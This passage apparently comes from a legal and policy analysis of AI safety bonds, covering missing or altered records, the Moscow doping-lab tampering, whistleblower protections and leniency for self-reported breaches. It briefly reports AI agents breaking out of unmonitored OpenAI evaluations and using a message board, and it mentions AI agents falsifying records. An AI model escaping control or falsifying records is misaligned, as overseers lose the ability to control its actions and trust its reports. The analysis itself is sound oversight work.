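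The rule helped the workers to show how much work they had done when records were missing, but they still had to prove that they had done some. They claimed that the company had underpaid them by about 56 minutes a day, but they failed to prove that they were working during all of that time. They succeeded only on the time they spent walking and preparing for work.

Congress largely reversed the result on walking time in 1947, but the rule about missing records survived. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court let workers at a pork plant rely on averages from an expert's videos to show how long they spent putting on protective gear.

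Under the example bond, this rule would help most in deciding whether a model was in wide use. Suppose a witness proves that some staff used an untested model, but the developer kept no access logs. The adjudicator questions 15 employees chosen at random, and 12 say they used it, so the best estimate is that 80 percent of the staff did. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent, but even the low end would count as wide use. A developer that kept no logs would have little basis for objecting that the estimate was imprecise.

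The rule is not enough for a missed test, where the dispute is usually over whether the test happened. The bond's presumption clause covers such disputes.

### The Moscow laboratory case

Records may also be altered, as they were in a dispute over a drug-testing laboratory in Moscow. Investigators for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) concluded in 2016 that the laboratory had been reporting doped Russian athletes' samples as clean. WADA wanted the laboratory's database and raw test data to pursue individual athletes. For years the Russian authorities refused, saying they had sealed the data for a criminal investigation.

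In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, on condition that WADA received authentic data for 2011 to 2015. A WADA team copied the data in January 2019.

WADA could check the data because a whistleblower had given it a 2015 copy of the database in 2017. Sports Integrity Initiative (2019) published the findings of WADA's compliance committee, which compared the two copies. The copies matched in many respects, but hundreds of presumptive positive findings were missing from the newer one, and someone had deleted or altered the related raw data and PDF files.

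According to the investigators' report, quoted by Sports Integrity Initiative (2019), someone also deleted a vast number of files from 12 instrument computers and a disk between 21 and 25 July 2016. *WADA bans Russia from major global competitions for four years* reported that the committee found back-dated computer systems and files.

Someone had also planted fake messages in the database. The messages made it look as if Grigory Rodchenkov, the former laboratory director who had exposed the scheme, had been extorting money from athletes. Some of the changes took place while WADA's team was in the laboratory copying the data, according to a legal note by WADA (2021).

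In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), RUSADA argued before the Court of Arbitration for Sport that the changes to the records came from routine operations and unstable systems. Routine maintenance might explain missing files, but it would hardly explain fabricated messages that incriminated a whistleblower. Applying the balance of probabilities, the arbitrators found that the records had been deliberately altered, and wrote that they would have had no doubt even under a stricter Swiss standard.

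WADA had sought four years of penalties, including bans on the Russian flag at the Olympics and world championships and on hosting those events. The arbitrators agreed that the breach "could hardly be more serious", but they imposed two years and exempted some lesser competitions. They thought lighter penalties would be enough, and WADA complained that they hadn't fully explained why. RUSADA (2021) disputed the findings about the data but decided not to challenge the award.

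Nobody had shown that RUSADA itself altered any data, and WADA's committee accepted that RUSADA was not at fault. RUSADA was still liable because it had to ensure that WADA received authentic data, and the arbitrators thought the system would be "toothless" if an agency could blame someone else. A bond contract could similarly make a developer responsible for its records, even if a contractor or one of the developer's own AI agents falsified them.

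Because the condition required authentic data, the arbitrators could also find a breach without working out what each deleted file had contained. The duty to keep test results has the same effect in the example bond, but it has to be in force before any results are deleted or altered. WADA's case concentrated on changes made from November 2018 onwards, and the rules it relied on had taken effect only in April of that year.

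The penalty could not restore the missing evidence. The committee's report, obtained by the Russian news agency TASS, concluded that the manipulation had made it impossible to investigate 145 of 298 athletes. A complete second copy from the start would have been more useful than any penalty.

### Monitoring switched off and logs deleted on schedule

OpenAI's monitors didn't run on the evaluations in which its agents broke out, so they generated no alerts. Rule 37(e) doesn't help, because it covers electronic records that existed and were lost. *Mt. Clemens* is a closer precedent, but the employer in that case had a legal duty to keep records, and OpenAI had no evident duty to monitor those evaluations. If a company never monitors its evaluations, an adjudicator can infer almost nothing from the lack of alerts about whether a particular run went wrong, but may be able to infer quite a lot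 about whether the company took adequate precautions, if that is what it promised.

Scheduled deletion used to have special protection. The 2006 version of Rule 37(e), quoted in Johnson and Gish's *Developments in Spoliation Case Law in the Second Year* (2018), normally barred sanctions under the federal rules for data lost through "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. The 2015 revision removed that provision, as e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* shows. A routine schedule is still a good explanation for a loss, but only until the company should expect a dispute, as OpenAI should have after the attorneys general's preservation letter in August.

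The most suitable rule therefore depends on what the developer had promised and whether anyone changed its normal practice.

| What happened | What a bond adjudicator should do |
|---|---|
| The developer never monitored evaluations and had not promised to | Draw no inference about what the alerts would have shown |
| It normally monitored them, but someone disabled the monitor for the disputed run | Infer that the alerts would have hurt the developer, unless it proves an innocent reason |
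| It had promised to monitor and didn't | Find a breach of that promise, and estimate the extent of any proven misconduct from the claimant's evidence |
| An unchanged schedule deleted logs before anyone expected a dispute | Draw no inference, unless the contract required the developer to keep them |
| The schedule kept running after a complaint | Cure the harm if this was an oversight, and presume the worst if it was deliberate |
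| Someone shortened the schedule shortly before the complaint | Require the developer to prove an innocent reason |

The developer's own settings may be the only evidence of whether someone disabled a monitor or shortened a schedule. The contract should also require the developer to keep the history of those settings.

### Do harsh inferences encourage hoarding or punish accidents?

A company that fears an adverse inference may decide to keep everything. The committee that revised Rule 37(e) was responding partly to complaints that companies were spending too much on preserving evidence. But AI test records are cheap to store. A million-token transcript takes up about four megabytes, so 100,000 of them would take up about 400 gigabytes and cost perhaps $10 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

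If developers keep every record for fear that a deletion will be held against them, hackers could steal users' conversations or hazardous test material. The contract can reduce this risk by listing the records that the developer must keep and barring any inference from the routine deletion of other records before a dispute. Developers might also respond to harsh rules by creating fewer records, so failing to make a required record should count against them at least as heavily as losing one.

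Accidental loss is a more serious objection. A developer that launches five models a year and runs 40 named tests on each holds about 1,000 results at any time. If each result has a 0.1 percent chance of being lost by accident in a given year, the developer will lose about one a year. Few companies would post a bond if each loss cost them $100 million.

A second copy nearly removes the problem. If it has the same 0.1 percent chance of failure, independent of the first, the developer would lose both copies of a result about once in 1,000 years. Even full forfeiture would then cost an honest developer only an expected $100,000 a year. The failures wouldn't be independent if both copies were in one data centre, which is another reason to leave one with the depositary.

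The contract could still charge only $500,000, the same as for a missed deposit, when a developer proves that it ran the test and lost the result by accident. The proof should include outside evidence, such as a cloud provider's report of the failure.

Which results are lost can also be evidence. If a random fault destroys one of 1,000 results, the chance that it destroys the result of a test chosen in advance is 1 in 1,000. The loss of the biology result would therefore be very suspicious if the claimant had chosen that test before anyone knew its result was missing, but much less so if the claimant had chosen it after searching the depositary's certificates for a gap.

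## What can whistleblowers prove, and what protects them?

When a test log is missing, somebody may still remember whether the test ran. An insider can help a claimant by identifying records to demand, supplying documents, or testifying about what people at the company knew and when.

### What an insider can add to a case

The safest option for an insider is to point to records without taking any. Suppose an engineer tells the claimant under the example bond that the biology test on version 41 crashed on 3 March, and that her team discussed it in a particular chat channel. Even if the tip isn't admissible as evidence, it lets the claimant make a document request specific enough to meet the International Bar Association's rules.

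But a tip is of little use without the power to follow it up. Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, asked OpenAI for logs in August 2026 and complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released them (Casar, 2026).

Documents can prove much more. A whistleblower had given WADA an earlier copy of the Moscow laboratory's data, so WADA could show that the data had changed. If a developer has deposited a log's fingerprints and later deletes the log, an insider's copy can replace it, and comparing the copy with the fingerprints will show whether it is genuine. However, insiders usually have only what their jobs let them see, and they may have copied only the alarming part of a conversation.

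The company may also sue over the copying. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against an employee who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of files to support a fraud claim. The court left open whether public policy might excuse more selective copying, but said an employee would have to justify why taking the documents was reasonably necessary. An engineer who copies one test record is therefore in a much better position than one who copies a whole drive.

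Testimony is most useful for showing what people knew, but few employees see the whole of a launch, so the weight of a witness's testimony depends partly on her place in the testing process. Suppose one in ten disputed launches involves a breach, and an honest engineer testifies that she never heard of anyone running the biology test. If she would have heard about 90 percent of real runs, her testimony is ten times as likely after a breach as after compliance, and it raises the chance of a breach from 10 percent to about 53 percent. If she would have heard about only half of them, the chance rises to about 18 percent.

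Insiders also know many things only because a colleague told them. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. US federal courts make an exception for an employee's statement about their own work when it is used against the employer, so a tester's message that the team had skipped the biology test would probably be admissible. California's rule is narrower and generally requires the speaker to have had authority to speak for the company. Neither rule normally binds arbitrators, who can admit the message and decide how much weight to give it.

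An insider may have a grudge, a job with a rival or a financial interest in the outcome. These are good reasons to look for corroboration, but they don't make a log the insider points to any less reliable if it matches its deposited fingerprint.

### What OpenAI's executives were told

The best recent example of insider evidence about what a company knew concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to that report, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

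The Times had seen messages containing the warnings, but its article cites only the workers for the claim that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards. An adjudicator would want internal records to confirm that claim.

The emails would be strong evidence that executives had notice of the problem. Hearsay would be only a minor obstacle, because a claimant could offer the emails to show that executives were warned rather than to prove that the monitoring was poor. OpenAI has in any case admitted that its monitors did not run on the evaluations in question.

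The published extract does not show that the executives knew agents were escaping or using a message board, so it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the message board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting incidents. But it makes their ignorance harder to excuse.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which 20 House Democrats said that OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar had not mentioned these warnings. The same day, OpenAI said that its new monitors had caught the breach more than 30 hours early in a replay, which suggests that the employees had identified an important gap.

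### Have insiders changed an outcome?

No adjudicator is publicly known to have relied on an insider's evidence in 2025 or 2026 to find that an AI safety commitment was broken. The Times report has changed what lawmakers ask OpenAI, but it has not yet led to a finding.

Former employees may have had some influence on OpenAI's restructuring. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes an open letter in which they and outside experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. OpenAI later accepted safety conditions in its agreement with California, but many others had also lobbied the attorneys general, and nobody has shown how much the letter contributed.

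Other insiders have had a political effect by making forecasts about the technology, but even a well-informed forecast doesn't show that a company missed a test. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the City Council in October. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that researchers' warnings had led members of Congress to call for new rules.

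A lawsuit against xAI could produce more specific evidence. Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer, says his supervisor rejected his safety proposals and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. He sued in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The suit is about his firing, but if it reaches discovery, he could demand internal records about how xAI tested its Grok models. No ruling is publicly known.

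### California Labor Code section 1107.1

Kim has to rely on older California law because xAI fired him before section 1107.1 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 added the section to the state's Labor Code. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees for reporting, or to stop them from reporting by contract. The text on FindLaw sets out the main conditions:

- **Who can report.** The section protects a "covered employee", which SB 53 defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
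- **What they can report.** The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities create a catastrophic risk, one that puts the public in specific and substantial danger.
- **Who can receive the report.** The list consists of the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

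Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. These reports could help a claimant prove what the board knew, because a director who had received one could hardly say that nobody had raised the problem.

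Subsection (g) shifts the burden of proof in retaliation lawsuits. Suppose the engineer in the example tells the attorney general that her company skipped the biology test, contrary to its published framework, and the company fires her two months later.

1. She has to show that it is more likely than not that her report was a contributing factor in the firing. It need not have been the only reason.
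2. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

If the judge is 60 percent sure that the report contributed and 60 percent sure that the company would have fired her regardless, she wins. This standard is far more favourable to employees than *McDonnell Douglas*, which only requires an employer to produce evidence of a lawful reason. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court refused to apply *McDonnell Douglas* to an older whistleblower provision with nearly the same wording. A paint salesman in that case said his employer had fired him for reporting a scheme to mis-tint slow-selling paint, and the employer blamed his poor sales. The court held that he did not have to prove this explanation was a pretext.

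But the burden shifts to the company only on why it fired her. She can win without proving that anybody skipped the test, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe it, so a retaliation verdict doesn't prove the breach. If an authentic log later shows that the test ran on 3 March, she can keep her damages and the company keeps its $100 million bond. Conversely, the company might prove that it fired her for harassing a colleague and still forfeit the bond because the test never took place.

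### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's firing of three safety staff, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026, shows how hard it can be to qualify for the burden shift. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). According to Constantin, OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders who studied the agents.

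In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports the employees' side. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not act on her request to remove it. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the incident. All three employees deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

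Conversations with METR or Redwood would not count under section 1107.1, because neither organisation is on the list of recipients. The three would have to show that they had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager or an official, and that this contributed to the firing. Only then would OpenAI have to prove its explanation by clear and convincing evidence, perhaps by showing that it had fired others for similar violations. The use of disappearing messages is a problem for both sides, because the best evidence of what the researchers told Greenblatt may be gone. None of the three is publicly known to have filed a retaliation suit.

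Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in first. But the dismissals could easily discourage the employees who know which records to ask for.

### Is the California law too narrow?

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* objects that contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although developers often rely on them for red-teaming and safety tests. It also criticises the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An employee can rarely calculate whether a novel danger would reach that level. The state's penalty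 for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large developer.

The harm threshold matters less for broken promises than for other dangers. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its published framework, so an employee can report a skipped test without estimating the potential harm. LawAI points out that section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects every employee who reports a violation of law, including SB 53. The distinction between covered and other employees therefore matters little here. Excluding contractors does leave a gap, because an outside tester may be the only person who knows that a test never started.

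Besides the small fine, a company risks having to pay damages, which an employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that section 1107.1 doesn't specify which damages are available and permits agreements that send such disputes to arbitration. An employer could use arbitration to keep the engineer's testimony out of public view.

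The anonymous channel also has weaknesses. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, and that the person may be easy to guess if only a few people can use the channel. An employee may also use the channel in good faith but lack the "reasonable cause" that protection from retaliation requires.

Companies, by contrast, worried that the law would protect too many people. Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members, but amendments in early September 2025 removed them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more of them would use them unfairly. He said Encode had also taken seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets has some force for contractors, who may work for several rival developers.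 However, the law protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, so it gives nobody a right to publish a secret or pass it to a competitor. Covering contractors on the same terms would seem a modest risk.

Under section 1107.1, an employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt. The section's text therefore doesn't support the same article's claim that the section protects employees mostly after harm has occurred.

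### Federal and European protection

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can disclose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1107.1 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers, and violations of law | No enactment publicly known |
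| EU Whistleblower Directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and people who help them report | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Employees, contractors and consultants | Trade secrets, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law | In force since 2016 |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed it, but it has stayed in committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own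 whistleblower provisions.

The federal bill would protect someone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen the July break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected the employee, because the danger might not yet have involved breaking any law. The bill would also void agreements that force such disputes into arbitration.

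Congress could also weaken protection by overriding state AI laws. In December 2025 a coalition led by the National Whistleblower Center (2025) urged it not to, arguing that an override would strip away safeguards for whistleblowers. Without a federal replacement, a broad override could remove section 1107.1 and leave AI employees with only general whistleblower law.

European law goes further than California's in shifting the burden of proof to employers. Employees only have to show that they made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal. The employer then has to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. But the EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports about breaches of law, so it may not cover a report that a company broke a promise that goes beyond the AI Act.

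The US trade-secret provision protects against a narrower risk, that the company will sue over the disclosure itself. A person isn't liable under trade-secret law for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. It doesn't excuse hacking into files the person had no right to open, and it doesn't rule out every claim for breach of contract. The employee may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a company's suit against an employee who had given documents to his lawyer, because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he qualified.

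None of these laws fits a private bond well, because breaking a bond contract is not necessarily a violation of law, and a private claimant or arbitrator is not a government official. The contract should therefore name the adjudicator as a permitted recipient of reports and have the developer waive confidentiality claims over those made in good faith. It should extend the same promise to contractors and outside evaluators, and copy the burden shift in subsection (g) for anyone who suffers retaliation.

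### Do rewards bring insiders forward?

Legal protection at best returns whistleblowers to where they started, and many will expect to end up worse off. Sayidali and colleagues recount that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The best-known evidence on rewards is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person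 said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

The economists examined the effect of money by comparing health care with other industries. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such fraud is common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent of those in other industries, and the study found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous suits.

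This is good evidence that rewards help, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Health care differs from other industries in ways besides the reward, and a study of exposed frauds leaves out those that nobody found. AI researchers also tend to be well paid, so a modest reward might persuade fewer of them to speak out, and some have already done so without one.

### Should an informant receive part of the bond?

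A share of the forfeited money could make up for what an informant loses. Suppose an engineer expects a report to cost her $3 million in equity and pay, and that a true report leads to forfeiture 60 percent of the time. The reward would have to be at least $5 million, or 5 percent of the example bond, to cover her loss. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. The same share of the example bond would be $10 million to $30 million, which is probably more than necessary.

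Rewards could tempt people to invent breaches, especially people who are about to lose their jobs anyway and have little left to risk. If an invented report had a 1 percent chance of success, it would be worth $50,000 to the informant with a $5 million reward and $300,000 with a $30 million one. With either reward, the report would cost an honest developer an expected $1 million plus defence costs. Paying only when records confirm the breach would make invention much harder, since the informant would also have to forge evidence. The contract could also deny rewards to anyone who knowingly makes a false report and let the developer recover its costs from them.

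An employee who runs the tests could deliberately skip one and then report the omission to collect a reward. The False Claims Act lets a court reduce the reward of a person who planned the violation, and a bond contract should pay such a person nothing.

Rewards can also encourage people to delay reporting. An engineer who reports a missing test before launch earns nothing, because the developer will run the test and there will be no forfeiture, but she may earn $5 million if she stays silent until the launch. The contract could pay perhaps $250,000 for an early warning that leads the developer to run a missing test, and refuse the larger reward to anyone who knew of the gap before launch and could safely have reported it.

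With those limits, a reward of about 5 percent seems worth including. It should come from the forfeited money after a finding of breach, and any ban on private settlements should also cover the informant. The reward would also give a developer a reason to report a breach before an employee does.

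## Should a developer that reports its own breach forfeit less?

A developer that has broken its commitment and fears an informant can report the breach itself or keep quiet and hope nobody else reports it. If reporting means losing the whole $100 million, it will keep quiet. Reducing the penalty for developers that report their own breaches, known as leniency, gives it a reason to come forward, but too large a reduction would make the commitment cheap to break.

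### What a confession should cost

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the reduction can be. In its model, an authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on those it catches. Anyone who reports their own harmful act pays a smaller sum, *r*, and avoids the examination.

1. Someone who keeps quiet expects to lose *p* × *s*.
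2. They will therefore report if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.
3. If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, committing the act costs the same as it did before, so the same people commit it.

Suppose a developer has skipped the biology test under the example bond, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone will find out and prove it. Keeping quiet costs an expected $30 million. A risk-neutral developer, meaning one that cares only about its average loss, will report the breach if confessing costs $29 million. This lower forfeit barely weakens deterrence, because skipping the test becomes profitable when it earns the developer more than $29 million instead of more than $30 million. A more cautious developer would pay somewhat over $30 million to avoid the risk.

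Kaplow and Shavell emphasise that the authority need not examine people who confess. Under the bond, that might save the $1 million cost of an inspection. They mention only in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill helps people contain it. Early news is probably worth more here, because once a developer admits that nobody tested a model for biological-weapons abilities, it can run the test or withdraw the model.

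Waiving the entire forfeit for a developer that reports its own breach would remove the deterrent. If skipping a promised test lets a developer launch two weeks early and earn an extra $10 million, it could launch, report the breach the next day and keep the money.

Leniency can't replace access to evidence, because the amount a developer would forfeit to report its own breach also depends on how likely claimants are to prove it. If better access to records raises that chance from 30 to 60 percent, a developer can forfeit nearly $60 million and still be better off confessing. At a 9 percent chance, confessing is worthwhile only if the developer forfeits no more than about $9 million, so one that stands to earn $10 million by skipping the test will skip it whether or not it reports.

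A single price for confessing can greatly weaken deterrence when developers know more than the contract's drafters about their own chances of being caught. Suppose half of those in breach have a 10 percent chance and half have a 50 percent chance. At a price of $29 million, only the second half confess, and they pay $29 million instead of an expected $50 million. The average expected loss for a breach falls from $30 million to $19.5 million. Kaplow and Shavell propose varying the price with the evidence, so that the reduction for confessing is large when the police have little evidence and small when they already have a strong case.

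### The race to confess in cartels

The best-known leniency programme is for cartels, in which companies secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The US Justice Department revised its programme in 1993 to make leniency automatic for the first qualifying company to confess before an investigation began. That company and its cooperating employees avoid criminal prosecution. The department's manual, *7-3.000*, calls this Type A leniency. Type B leniency is available after an investigation has begun, if the department doesn't yet have enough evidence to convict the company.

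According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), a company that reports first receives a "marker" that holds its place in line. It must then disclose promptly, cooperate fully and remedy the misconduct. The firm credits the programme with helping to secure billions of dollars in fines over three decades.

The leniency programme's effect is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) instead models how the number of discovered cartels should change. If leniency works, discoveries should jump at first, as existing cartels come to light, and later fall below their old level because fewer cartels form. Miller tested this using every US cartel indictment and equivalent charge over 20 years, and the results were consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence.

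This evidence is good but not conclusive, because it concerns one policy change in one country. Congress had also raised the maximum corporate fine for price-fixing tenfold in 1990, which could have discouraged some cartels. In laboratory games, players generally form fewer cartels when leniency is available, although in some experiments the cartels that do form charge higher prices.

The programme relies on each company's fear that another will confess first, which a lone developer doesn't face. Suppose two companies fix prices, a conviction would cost each $100 million, and investigators have a 10 percent chance of catching them unaided. Each company would expect to lose $10 million by keeping quiet. But if each thinks there is an even chance that the other will confess, keeping quiet carries a 55 percent risk of conviction and an expected loss of $55 million. The department can let the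 first company off completely because neither can count on being first and the other still pays. A developer that skipped a test has no partner who might confess, so complete immunity would let it break its commitment without penalty, the outcome that Kaplow and Shavell use their model to warn against.

A developer that breaches alone has no rival that might report it first, as a cartel member does, but an employee who might report it partly fills that role. Suppose outsiders have a 10 percent chance of proving the breach, ten employees know about it, and each has an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it with good evidence. The overall chance of proof is then about 34 percent. The developer can lower this to about 18 percent by letting only three employees know. An employee is also a weaker threat than a cartel member, because a cartel member can hand over company files and escape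 punishment, while an employee who reports may lose a career.

In 2025 the Justice Department's antitrust division began offering rewards to informants who report cartels, after a period in which leniency applications had reportedly declined. King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* warns companies that their employees may now be competing with them to report first, and that employees will probably become ineligible for a reward once the company has a marker. A bond that copies this last rule should make an exception for an employee whose internal warning prompted the company's confession, because denying her the reward would encourage others to bypass their managers.

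Hockeimer, Broz and colleagues (2025) report in *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment* that the department now also requires applicants for cartel leniency to give grand jury and trial testimony. This should produce better evidence against the other companies, but it makes confessing less attractive.

For a lone developer, the Justice Department's policy on corporate crimes other than antitrust violations is a closer model, because companies don't compete to report first and the policy reduces penalties in tiers. Insurance Journal's *DOJ Urges Companies to Report Criminal Misconduct in New Nationwide Policy* (2026) reported in March that a single policy would apply across the department for the first time, except in antitrust cases. According to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*, some companies that don't qualify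 for full credit can still have their fines cut by 50 to 75 percent.

### The environmental Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency also gives leniency to companies that have no accomplices. Its Audit Policy dates from 1995, and the current version took effect in 2000. The policy divides a civil penalty into a part that reflects the gravity of the violation and a part that recovers what the company gained by it. A company that meets all nine of the policy's conditions pays none of the gravity part, and one that meets all but systematic discovery has it reduced by 75 percent. In either case, the agency can still collect the company's gain.

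| Condition | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance system |
| Voluntary discovery | It did not find the violation through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law required |
| Prompt disclosure | It reported in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if the law required |
| Independence | It reported before a regulator would probably have found the violation, alone or with a third party's information |
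| Correction | It fixed the problem, usually within 60 days of discovery |
| Prevention | It took steps to stop the violation from happening again |
| No repetition | It had no closely related violation at the same site in three years, and no pattern across its sites in five |
| No excluded harm | The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no order or consent agreement |
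| Cooperation | It cooperated with the agency |

Recovering the gain is worth copying. Under the bond, a developer that earned $10 million by launching early should never pay less than $10 million, however quickly it confesses. But if confessing only cancels the profit, and staying quiet might let the developer keep it, the developer would do better to stay quiet unless the chance of forfeiture is high enough.

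There is fairly encouraging evidence that companies that report themselves go on to behave better. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Those that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less, but the evidence for both effects was strong only among facilities with clean records. The abstract of the 2011 journal version reports that disclosing firms improved and concludes that they deserved the regulatory relief. Neither result comes from an experiment, so managers who already meant to improve may have been more willing to disclose.

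Companies may also report mostly minor violations. In *Big field, small potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered. The typical disclosure was relatively minor, so they questioned the agency's claims of success. Similarly, a bond adjudicator who receives dozens of reports of late paperwork and none of skipped tests should not assume that developers are running every test.

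Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to the EPA between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused a penalty reduction because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times, according to EHS Daily Advisor. Serious cases may have been rare, or the agency may not have looked hard for them. The EPA's inspector general gave some support to the second explanation, finding that the agency's screening of electronic disclosures lacked adequate controls to identify criminal conduct and possible imminent hazards, as National Law Review reported.

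The harm exclusion seems a mistake for a bond. If someone has used an untested model to work on a weapon, the public needs the developer to come forward immediately, and an exclusion would give it a reason to stay quiet. A better rule would let the developer keep its reduction but leave it fully liable to anyone it harmed.

### Should claimants see the confession?

A developer that reports its own breach gives other potential plaintiffs strong evidence, which discourages reporting. Suppose a developer expects to lose $30 million if it stays silent, and reporting would add $15 million to its expected losses in other lawsuits. It will report only if the forfeiture is less than $15 million. If the report could not be used as evidence in those lawsuits, the bond could set the forfeiture at any amount below $30 million and the developer would still have a reason to report.

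This conflict has arisen in European cartel law. In *Pfleiderer* (2011), a German company that had bought paper from cartel members asked the national competition authority for its file, including the leniency applications. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not forbid access and left national courts to weigh each request. A company deciding whether to confess therefore couldn't know whether its customers would later read its application.

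The EU's Damages Directive, Directive 2014/104, replaced that case-by-case weighing with fixed rules. Under Article 6, a national court can never order anyone to disclose a leniency statement for a damages claim. The court can order disclosure of other material prepared specifically for the investigation, such as answers to the authority's questions, only after the authority closes its proceedings. Evidence that existed independently of the investigation stays open to disclosure, even if the company gave the authority a copy. A claimant who suspects that a company has labelled ordinary documents as a leniency statement can ask the court to check.

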